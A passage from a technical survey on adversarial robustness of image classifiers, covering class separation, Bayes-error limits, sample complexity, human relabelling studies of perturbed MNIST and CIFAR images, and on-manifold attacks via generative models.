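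If two classes touch in one dimension, a modest sample is enough to show it. Images vary in many more dimensions, where the gap between sampled classes closes extremely slowly as the sample grows. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, estimated that CIFAR-10 varies in about 28 dimensions, based on how the distance to the nearest neighbour falls as the dataset grows. If two classes overlapped in a 28-dimensional space, the chance that a random pair of their images lies within distance t would grow as t²⁸. Reducing the separation from 0.212 to 0.062 would require the closest pair to be 3.4 times closer, which would take about 10¹⁵ times as many pairs, or 30 million times as many images. One would therefore expect the measured gap whether or not the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since in all four datasets the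 test-to-training distance, which comes from fewer pairs, is larger than the training-to-training distance.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a good answer for predicting test scores. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 2ε of a training image from another class, so probably fewer than 0.03% of new images are. But the 50,000 training images are a very small part of all the images that could occur, and a new image may be close to an image from another class that nobody has photographed.

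The number of close pairs affects a score more than the distance between the closest pair. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, pair images from two classes that are at most 2ε apart, using each image at most once. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair. With 2,000 images per class and 400 such pairs, every classifier fails on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, an error of at least 10%. They prove that for two classes the largest matching gives exactly the lowest achievable error on the sample.

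This method gave uninteresting bounds in the ℓ∞ norm for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the classes were so well separated. The ℓ2 results show that separation is a poor guide to how hard robust training is. The attacker needed a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce every classifier to guessing, so the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart by this measure. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST.

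The gap between samples also doesn't determine the true labels of the points inside it. Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees accuracy only on inputs from the data distribution, and it assigns every other input the label of the nearest class. In the number line example, their construction produces the classifier that switches at 0.5, even though the true class boundary is at 0.3.

### Bounds from overlapping classes

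Some images have no certain label. If a particular blurry image shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best possible classifier labels it "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error rate averaged over all inputs.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. They spread each input's probability evenly over its epsilon-ball and then find where the spread-out classes overlap. On the number line, this happens wherever balls from different classes overlap. Their bound on certified robust accuracy also counts inputs close to the boundary between the spread-out classes as failures.

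The bound is informative when the distribution is known. Moons is a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents with a Bayes error of 8.5%. Zhang and Sun calculate that no classifier can exceed 85.7% robust accuracy on it at ε = 0.15, and their trained network reached a certified 84.2%.

For CIFAR-10 they calculate a limit of 67.49% at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. This limit is very doubtful, because by July 2026 the best network withstood standard attacks on 75.28% of test images at 8/255, and a network that is robust within a given radius of an image is also robust within any smaller radius. The limit can be right only if those attacks miss a great many failures even at 2/255.

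The most likely cause is the estimate of the distribution. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads probability over a small region around each image. In 3,072 dimensions, the overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of those regions. They estimated the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than 5.2%, so most of the forced failures, about 32% of images, come from the estimated closeness of the classes rather than from ambiguous images.

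In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun say that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty always remains. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of the images received more than one label. A single stray answer puts an image in that third, so the figure overstates the ambiguity. Some ambiguity is real, but it cannot be detected by measuring distances between classes, because a dataset with one label per image looks perfectly separated even if half of its labels were guesses.

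*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relaxes the robustness requirement by letting the classifier fail on a small share of the ball around each input, and proves that the achievable accuracy rises as that share grows.

### No free robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner may have no way to find it. Prach and Lampert prove this with a family of problems whose classes are widely separated. When the training set has 50,000 examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million patterns, and an arbitrary rule labels each pattern. The last coordinate is +δ for a positive label and −δ for a negative one, where δ is tiny.

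An accurate classifier is easy to learn, since the sign of the last coordinate always gives the label. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds each of the first 22 coordinates to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then applies the labeling rule. Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of these coordinates, so the 2-epsilon rule holds for every ε below 1.

But the learner does not know the rule. An attacker can set the tiny coordinate to 0, forcing the classifier to rely on the large ones. The training set contains at most 1.2% of the patterns, and because the rule is arbitrary, their labels give no information about the other patterns. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method is right on half of the unseen patterns, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. In general, for n training examples, the construction uses ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates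 and keeps robust accuracy below 51%. Prach and Lampert call the result "No Free Robustness".

They also prove that enough data always solves the problem. If some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ and inputs have d values between 0 and 1, then

n ≥ 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ

examples allow a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. With the radius of 0.106 that the CIFAR-10 measurements suggest, this is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. The estimate of 28 dimensions is far less pessimistic, but it still implies about 10³¹ images before a typical nearest neighbour is within an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

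Real labels are not arbitrary, so the theorem does not show whether the same pattern holds for photographs. Prach and Lampert looked for it in CIFAR-10, using networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, while more computation on the same data helped much less.

Next the researchers split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only these directions was 85% accurate. Like the tiny coordinate in the theorem, these directions are informative but easy to overwrite. The first 16 directions account for 72% of the variation. A network could fit them robustly on the training images, but its certified accuracy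 on the test images was only 31%. When they removed only the directions between these two groups, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%, compared with 94% and 62% on complete images.

The networks themselves were not the obstacle. One network could be certified on almost all its training images at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but still did poorly on test images. Another design reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function. When only the loss function was changed, it reached 61.7% certified accuracy and 76.8% ordinary accuracy.

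These experiments support Yang and colleagues' view that the difficulty lies in generalising to new images, but cast doubt on their remedy, because better training methods may be unable to replace missing data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a flat boundary can separate. If the classes are only just far enough apart, learning a robust boundary can take a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even where an accurate one is easier to learn. With some extra distance, the number no longer depends on the dimension. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves, for a broad family of distributions and a range of attack sizes, that no method can improve both its accuracy and its robustness at the best possible rate as data is added, a trade-off that comes from having limited data.

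### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The best-known comparison is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust network for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, which has the same architecture.

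Both figures are much higher than the 84.7% and 52.3% that Yang and colleagues reached in 2020, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than theirs. Since accuracy and robustness have risen together, much of the trade-off Yang's team observed came from the methods and data of the time. But the trade-off has not disappeared, as the record holder is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel finds that robust networks on this leaderboard are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

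Further progress seems to require far more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolates from networks of different sizes and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. People also score only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label. A classifier can score higher only by giving some of that tenth their original label anyway. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images must do this to reach 99.99%.

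## Handwritten digits whose true label changes inside the permitted distance

Measuring the distance between two classes does not show how people would label the images in between, so researchers have to make such images and ask them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this with MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The same five researchers had published a first version as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They found that a small change can turn one readable digit into another within distances at which some networks count as highly robust. A network that keeps its original label after such a change passes the robustness test even though it misclassifies the new digit.

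### Two opposite failures

Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly, and someone alters the image by at most ε. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the classifier can then fail:

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the classifier's label changes although the true label is supposed to have stayed the same. This is the usual kind.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes to another class but the classifier's label stays the same.

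In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classify it as a 3. A change that only makes the digit unreadable does not produce an invariance-based adversarial example, because the altered image must have a true label of its own.

They define the smallest class-changing perturbation of x as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : the true label of x + Δ is a different class }.

If we set aside unreadable images, label invariance holds at x whenever ε is smaller than ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. In the number-line example, where the true class boundary is at 0.3, ε* is 0.3 for the point at 0 and 0.7 for the point at 1. Nobody can compute ε* for a photograph or a digit, but when people give an altered image a new label, its distance from the original is an upper limit on ε*.

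A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity-based examples and as many invariance-based ones as possible. Jacobsen and colleagues also give a less extreme case, using the concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures an input's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can move a typical point on the inner sphere about 0.7 along the ignored coordinates to reach the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner". An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it "inner".

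The first attack is invariance-based and the second is sensitivity-based. Both end at outer points that the classifier labels "inner", and they differ only in where the attacker starts. Exact-in-the-ball risk counts both as classifier errors because it is based on comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input. Constant-in-the-ball risk, the usual score, counts only the second as an error.

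### Why a norm leaves one kind or the other

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. The usual norms are far from aligned. In one photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19, although random noise of the same size is almost invisible.

Suppose the norm is misaligned for an image x, so that some image of x's own class is further from x than the nearest image of another class, which is at distance ε*(x). With an ε up to ε*(x), the requirement does not cover that more distant image, and the classifier may get it wrong. With a larger ε, the ball includes the image of the other class, and a classifier that meets the requirement must get that image wrong.

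Requiring robustness within a fixed radius still allows some errors if the radius is small, and forces others if it is large. The true labelling makes neither kind of error, so the trade-off limits what a fixed-radius requirement can guarantee, but a classifier can still avoid both kinds.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance, which could solve this problem, is as hard as the classification task itself. Someone who had such a distance for digits could pick one labelled image of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest of the ten. This classifier would never make a mistake, because a new 7, for example, must be closer to the labelled 7 than to the other nine images. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they get the same label and 1 otherwise.

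The proof is correct, but alignment is a much stronger condition than a specification needs. Alignment requires a thin upright 7 to be closer to every thick, slanted or crossed 7 than to any 1. A specification only needs balls that stay on one side of the true class boundary, which any ordinary norm achieves if ε is small enough. So in practice the choice of radius matters more than the lack of a perfect distance.

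### Asking people to read the altered digits

The researchers altered the digits without using any particular network, so that they could pay for human labels once and reuse the images. Their program starts with a test image, such as an 8. It rotates training images of other digits by up to 20 degrees, and shifts, slants and resizes them, to find one close to the 8. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it then changes the value of each pixel in the 8 by at most ε towards that of the same pixel in the chosen image.

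They also used the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much. For this norm, the program copies over only the patches that seem to turn one digit into the other. Successful examples changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, about 3%.

One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. A radius of 0.4 is large enough to add new strokes at 40% of full brightness and dim existing strokes to 60%.

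Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, program | 55% |

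All evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless reading does not explain these results.

The 21% may be too high, however. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same figure in a table, but they report in the text that 14 of 100 images had an agreed new label and 74 had an agreed old one. The ℓ0 figure also differs, at 55 in the table and 48 in the text. The lower numbers probably apply the 70% threshold, while the higher ones count every image whose most common answer was new. Even 14% would be a serious problem for a requirement that assumes no labels change.

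In another respect, all the figures are too low. A successful alteration proves that the ball around a digit contains a different digit, but an attempt can fail even when the ball does contain one. At radius 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and a person with an editor succeeded on 88%, so the program evidently failed on most of the images that could have been altered successfully.

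### A certificate for the wrong answer

In 2019 other researchers published a network and proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, its label was correct and would stay the same under any change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on their altered digits. On the 100 images made by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, its label matched people's on 12%.

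People had changed their label on 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. A classifier that always repeated the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%, exactly the network's results. The developers' proof is correct, but they proved the wrong property, because the true label can change within a ball.

A classifier that always agreed with people would change its label within 0.4 of the original for 44 of the 50 digits altered by hand, and the usual test would count each change as a failure. Its certified accuracy on those digits could not exceed 12%, compared with 87% for the certified network on the full test set. The requirement at radius 0.4 is therefore accuracy-conflicting, as in the three-bit problem, where a classifier that always answers "no" scores higher than the true rule.

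The conflict is milder at a radius of 0.3. Human labelling could score at most 74% on the handmade sample, or 86% on the program's images by the strictest count. A network adversarially trained at that radius scored 92%.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how often several networks agreed with people's labels on the relabelled images. The table shows this agreement beside the usual robust accuracy, which treats the original label as correct. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white.

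| Network | Usual robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Usual robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The most robust networks agree with people least. This is partly true by definition, since a network that keeps its label throughout a ball must disagree with people wherever they change theirs. The samples are also small. The percentages at radius 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is probably seven digits. In the 2019 version, the baseline network agreed with people on none of the relabelled ℓ∞ images, so it did no better than the robust ones. The evidence that robust training reduces agreement with people therefore comes mainly from the later paper.

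That paper also tests networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's. Even networks trained for robustness below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one on these digits. Unlike the other results, this one does not follow from the robustness requirement, because a requirement at 0.1 does not force a network to mislabel an image 0.3 away. The training method extended the fixed label beyond the required radius. Robustness did not extend in the same way. The network trained at 0.3 kept the original label under attack on 92% of images at that radius but on only 7% at 0.4.

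### Incorrect or contradictory

Under the 2-epsilon rule, balls conflict if their centres are at most 2ε apart, which is 0.6 at radius 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so no two balls around them conflict, and the requirements, though incorrect, don't contradict each other.

At a permitted distance of 0.4, the critical distance is 0.8, which is more than 0.737. A few pairs of training digits therefore conflict, so no classifier can meet the requirement on the whole training set. But these pairs are unusually close, since *Adversarial Feature Alignment* gives 0.927 as the average distance between classes. The certified network met the requirement at 87% of the test digits, so conflicts can't be common among them either. Incorrect labels are much more widespread than these conflicts.

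Researchers still use the larger radius. Yang's team used 0.1 for MNIST, but *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks, lists 0.3 as the standard value. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares ways of training certified networks at 0.3 and finds that several reach nearly the same results, which suggests a performance barrier. The paper's explanation is that developers have already tuned these methods as far as they will go. The human study gives another reason not to pursue small gains at this radius, because a classifier with a higher score does not necessarily read digits better.

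### Why test images do not reveal the problem

The network mislabels many of these readable digits but still does well on ordinary test images, because MNIST contains hardly any digits like them. Its images are centred and straightened, and nearly all pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset collected in this way might never include their altered digits. In geometric terms, these digits lie off MNIST's data manifold but still have a clear true label.

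Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that sets every pixel above 0.5 to white and every other pixel to black before classifying an image. On a purely black and white image, this step removes any change smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Real MNIST images are almost black and white already, so the step reduces accuracy only slightly. But it also removes a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4, so the classifier receives the same black and white image as before, even though people now see a 4.

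Overly robust features are properties of an image that predict the label in a particular dataset, stay nearly the same when the image changes a lot, and have little to do with how people recognise the class. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, this number predicts the class 8 fairly well, and changing pixel values by up to 0.4 hardly affects it. It presumably predicts the class poorly for handwritten digits in general, since people can write thin or small 8s.

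Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to show how cleaning a dataset creates such features. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5 and always has the sign of the true class. Its second coordinate is +1 or −1 and, among all inputs, matches the class only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. After the people who collect the data discard unusual inputs, the second coordinate matches the class 99% of the time.

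A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is 99% accurate on the cleaned data. Its robust accuracy is also 99% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99, because reversing the sign of that coordinate takes a change of more than 1. The true labelling has a robust accuracy of 0% at the same radius, because it depends on the first coordinate and a change slightly larger than 0.5 reverses it. Test data drawn from the same cleaned source would not reveal that the classifier uses the wrong rule.

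One possible remedy in this model is to augment the training data with changes known to preserve the true label. If developers know that the second coordinate is irrelevant, they can randomise it so that only the first coordinate predicts the class. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues used small rotations and shifts. During training, an attacker rotated and shifted each image in ten random ways, added the worst ℓ∞ change it could find, and kept the most damaging result.

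Networks trained in this way agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the radius grew, and at 0.25 and above, training failed unless the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the radius in steps. That difficulty is a good sign, because a network trained on more varied digits has fewer shortcuts that still work after a large change, so the faults in the requirement begin to show up as poor scores. But networks trained at large radii still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

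### From digits to photographs

A radius of 0.3 on digits equals about 77 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps, roughly a tenth as large, so the rates for digits are weak evidence about photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust at large radii, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere as robustness improved. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25 steps reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32 steps could turn one class into another. Some researchers were already training networks for robustness at 32 steps.

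By 2024, networks were robust enough at 8 steps for researchers to check whether attacks of that size changed an image's true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images as invalid.

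In 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Many of these seem to show a clear object of the wrong class. The requirement at 8 steps is incorrect for those images, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are separated by far more than twice that distance. The remaining invalid images are mostly too ambiguous to have a true label.

This study's estimate that people would score about 90% on the attacked images assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack. On the other 2,629, the three people were right about 64% of the time. They did roughly 25 points better on the unaltered versions of the same images, but still mislabelled more than one in ten. About a third of their errors would therefore have occurred without any attack, because some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels.

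Three colleagues are also a very small panel. But the attack was looking for images that fool a network, so a search for images that fool people, like the one with the digit editor, might find more of them.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. This comparison is fairer, but the list of invalid images depends on the network under attack, so another network would need a new attack and a new round of human judging.

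Anecdotal support comes from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images from this dataset, both changed by at most 8 steps. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. This shows that such label changes can happen, but two images selected by the speaker are not enough to estimate how often.

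*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides the best evidence for larger photographs. The researchers used networks to design changes to ImageNet photographs, showed each result to people for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of size 30 designed with a network trained to be robust at an ℓ2 radius of 3 made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers chose a new category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

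A change of size 30 is ten times the radius used in training that network. Spread evenly over the photograph, it changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, compared with about 2 for a change of size 3. The study therefore shows that developers cannot raise the radius tenfold and still assume that the true label stays the same, but it does not show that the usual ℓ2 requirement for photographs is incorrect. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) concludes more generally that, because people respond to some small changes, such as faint line drawings laid over a photograph, a classifier that matches human vision should respond to them too.

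Networks can also keep a label after an image has changed so much that the object is hard to recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images while the attacked network kept the correct label with full confidence. A second network, trained separately, recognised only 49% of the most heavily altered images, and five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not help. The altered images mostly become coloured noise rather than another class, so they fall outside the definition of invariance-based examples. They also lie far beyond the usual radius, where a robustness requirement does not specify the correct label.

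The largest recent human study tests that outer region directly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, without keeping the pictures close to any real photograph. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

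The four classifiers' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because each answer matched exactly one of two classifiers that disagreed. None of the four stood out, whereas a classifier that shared people's class boundaries would have matched their answers in most of its disagreements with the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these seventeen, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more.

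## Image generators as a stand-in for the unknown manifold

Changing about 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Shifting a 3 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 3, even though some pixels along its edges go from black to white, the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm. A specification based on the data manifold could require a classifier to ignore the shift without requiring it to ignore new strokes. Nobody can write down the manifold of handwriting or photographs, so some researchers use a generative model, a network that learns from a dataset to produce similar images, and treat the set of images it can produce as the manifold.

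### Changing the code instead of the pixels

A generator G takes a short list of numbers, called the code z, and returns an image G(z). If codes have 10 numbers and images have 784 pixels, the images that G can produce form a set of at most 10 dimensions. To alter an image without leaving this set, an attacker finds a code that reproduces the image, changes the code slightly, and runs the generator again. An on-manifold attack searches for the most damaging change ζ to the code:

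maximise loss(f(G(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η.

The attacker can use PGD as before, because the gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier and the generator to the code. Under the corresponding specification, the classifier must assign the label y to every image G(z + ζ) with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η.

Neither this region nor the epsilon-ball contains the other. If one number in the code controls rotation, a rotation of a few degrees can move the edge of a stroke by a whole pixel, which takes the image out of every ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1. The epsilon-ball is full of faintly speckled images that no code produces.

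The radius η also has no fixed meaning in pixels, because the same step in the code may hardly alter one image and transform another. Label invariance therefore remains an assumption, namely that codes within η of an image's code produce images with the same label. If a single generator covers all the digits, a large enough step turns a 3 into a 5. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate generator for each class, provided that each one produces only images of its own class.

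### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used on-manifold attacks to test whether robustness and accuracy conflict. They made a dataset called FONTS, in which a program draws a letter from A to J in one of many typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. The program is the generator, so the manifold is known exactly. An on-manifold attack keeps the letter and typeface and adjusts only these four transformations, so the true label stays the same.

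They also used three datasets whose manifolds they had to learn: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). For each class, they trained a separate generator, a VAE-GAN, which combines an encoder that finds a code for a given image with a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

Ordinary pixel attacks produced images off the manifold. On FONTS, the researchers could check this by searching for the nearest letter the program could have drawn. The result is unsurprising because the manifold's codimension is so high that a random change would leave it too.

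On-manifold attacks also succeeded. Stutz and colleagues classify these failures as generalisation errors, because a slightly rotated A that the network mislabels is a letter the program could have drawn for the test set. Training on such letters, which they call on-manifold adversarial training, improved accuracy on new images. However, as with Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, a low test error does not rule out on-manifold attacks, because an attacker searches for the worst nearby input, which a test set of typical inputs may not include.

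On-manifold training lowered the test error but gave little protection against pixel attacks, while ordinary adversarial training protected against pixel attacks without the same gain in accuracy. This makes sense because the off-manifold images in an epsilon-ball never appear in the test set. A classifier can learn the right labels for them without changing any label on the manifold, as long as the tubes around different classes do not overlap.

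Stutz and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary robustness and generalisation do not necessarily conflict. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, summarise this work as showing that the two conflict when attacks are off-manifold. That claim is stronger than the original conclusion, which allows a network to be both accurate and robust to such attacks. Whether training produces such a network can depend on the network's design and the training method.

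### Splitting the risk into two directions

If on-manifold and off-manifold errors have different remedies, measuring them separately and adding the results would help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* that this almost works for two classes and the ℓ2 norm. They define each risk as the probability that a random input x with label y fails.

| Risk | x fails if the classifier gives a label other than y to |
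|---|---|
| Standard | x itself |
| On-manifold, budget ε | some point of the manifold within ε of x |
| Perpendicular, budget ε | some point within ε of x, at a right angle to the manifold |
| Adversarial, budget ε | any point within ε of x |

At a given budget, the adversarial risk is at least as high as each of the others. The harder question is how much higher it can be. The answer is

adversarial(ε) ≤ standard + perpendicular(ε) + on-manifold(2ε) + nearby(ε).

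The last term is the probability that x resists both on-manifold and perpendicular changes but has a neighbour on the manifold within 2ε that fails under a perpendicular change.

The terms come from splitting a successful attack, which moves x to x′, at p, the point of the manifold nearest to x′. Since p is within ε of x′, it is within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at p, x has an on-manifold error within 2ε. If it is right at p, the error arises in the perpendicular step from p to x′. That step counts towards the perpendicular risk if p is x, and otherwise towards one of the other terms.

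The theorem requires a smooth manifold of finite extent and an ε small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has a single nearest point on it. For a circle of radius 1, ε must be below 1, because the centre is the same distance from every point on the circle. The classifier's score must also vary continuously, and its decision boundary must be thin, with points of both labels arbitrarily close to every point on it.

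The nearby term can make up almost all of the adversarial risk. Suppose that all real inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 in the plane and belong to class A. A classifier assigns label A to every point within a distance of 1 from the line, except above and below 100 stretches of the line, where it assigns label A only at distances below 0.05. Each stretch is 0.0001 long, and every input is within 0.01 of a stretch. With ε = 0.1, the standard and on-manifold risks are 0, and the perpendicular risk is 1%, the total length of the stretches. The adversarial risk is 100%, because a slightly slanted step of at most 0.051 reaches an error from any input.

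If the perpendicular risk is exactly 0, the nearby term disappears and the adversarial risk is at most the standard risk plus the on-manifold risk at 2ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might improve robustness by training only against perpendicular changes. That plan is fragile because the adversarial risk can be 100% even when the perpendicular risk is only 1%, as in the example.

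The experiments do not really test the plan. In one, the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and the true label depends on which side of the vertical axis a point is on. The attack may change each coordinate by up to ε. The table compares an ordinary network's measured risk with the bound and with the score the true labelling would get if the vertical axis also separated the classes off the circle.

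| ε | Measured adversarial risk | Upper bound | Risk of the true labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 39.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | 19.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% |

Almost all of the network's risk is risk that a perfect classifier would also have. The classes touch at the top and bottom of the circle, so label invariance fails there, and the score counts correct label changes as errors. Training against perpendicular changes barely affected the figures because so little of the risk was avoidable.

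In another experiment, a sine curve separates the classes on a flat square with sides of 2π. At ε = 0.5, the ordinary network had an adversarial risk of 24.7%, and the adversarially trained one had 18.6%. The true labelling would have a risk of about 25.8%, while a straight boundary would have about 19.4%, even though it mislabels 10% of the inputs. Adversarial training therefore probably lowered the risk by smoothing out the curve, so here too the robustness requirement conflicts with accuracy.

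### Whether the specification should cover off-manifold inputs

Off-manifold inputs practically never occur in ordinary use, so someone who cares only about ordinary use has reason to leave them out of the specification. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, build this idea into a training method for datasets in which some classes have up to 100 times as many images as others. They argue that, for the rare classes, ordinary adversarial training drifts into regions the data does not support and bends the decision boundary to fit them.

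Their method keeps the usual ℓ∞ budget but changes what the training attack looks for. The attack maximises

loss − λ × (squared distance from the class's manifold).

It measures this distance in feature space, using the activations just before the network's last layer. A small generator for each class stands in for the manifold, and a larger λ keeps the attack closer to the generator's outputs. Xian and colleagues state that the ordinary robust risk, the average of the worst loss in each ball, exceeds their training objective by at most a term proportional to 1/λ. They assume that regions far from the manifold have "negligible probability mass".

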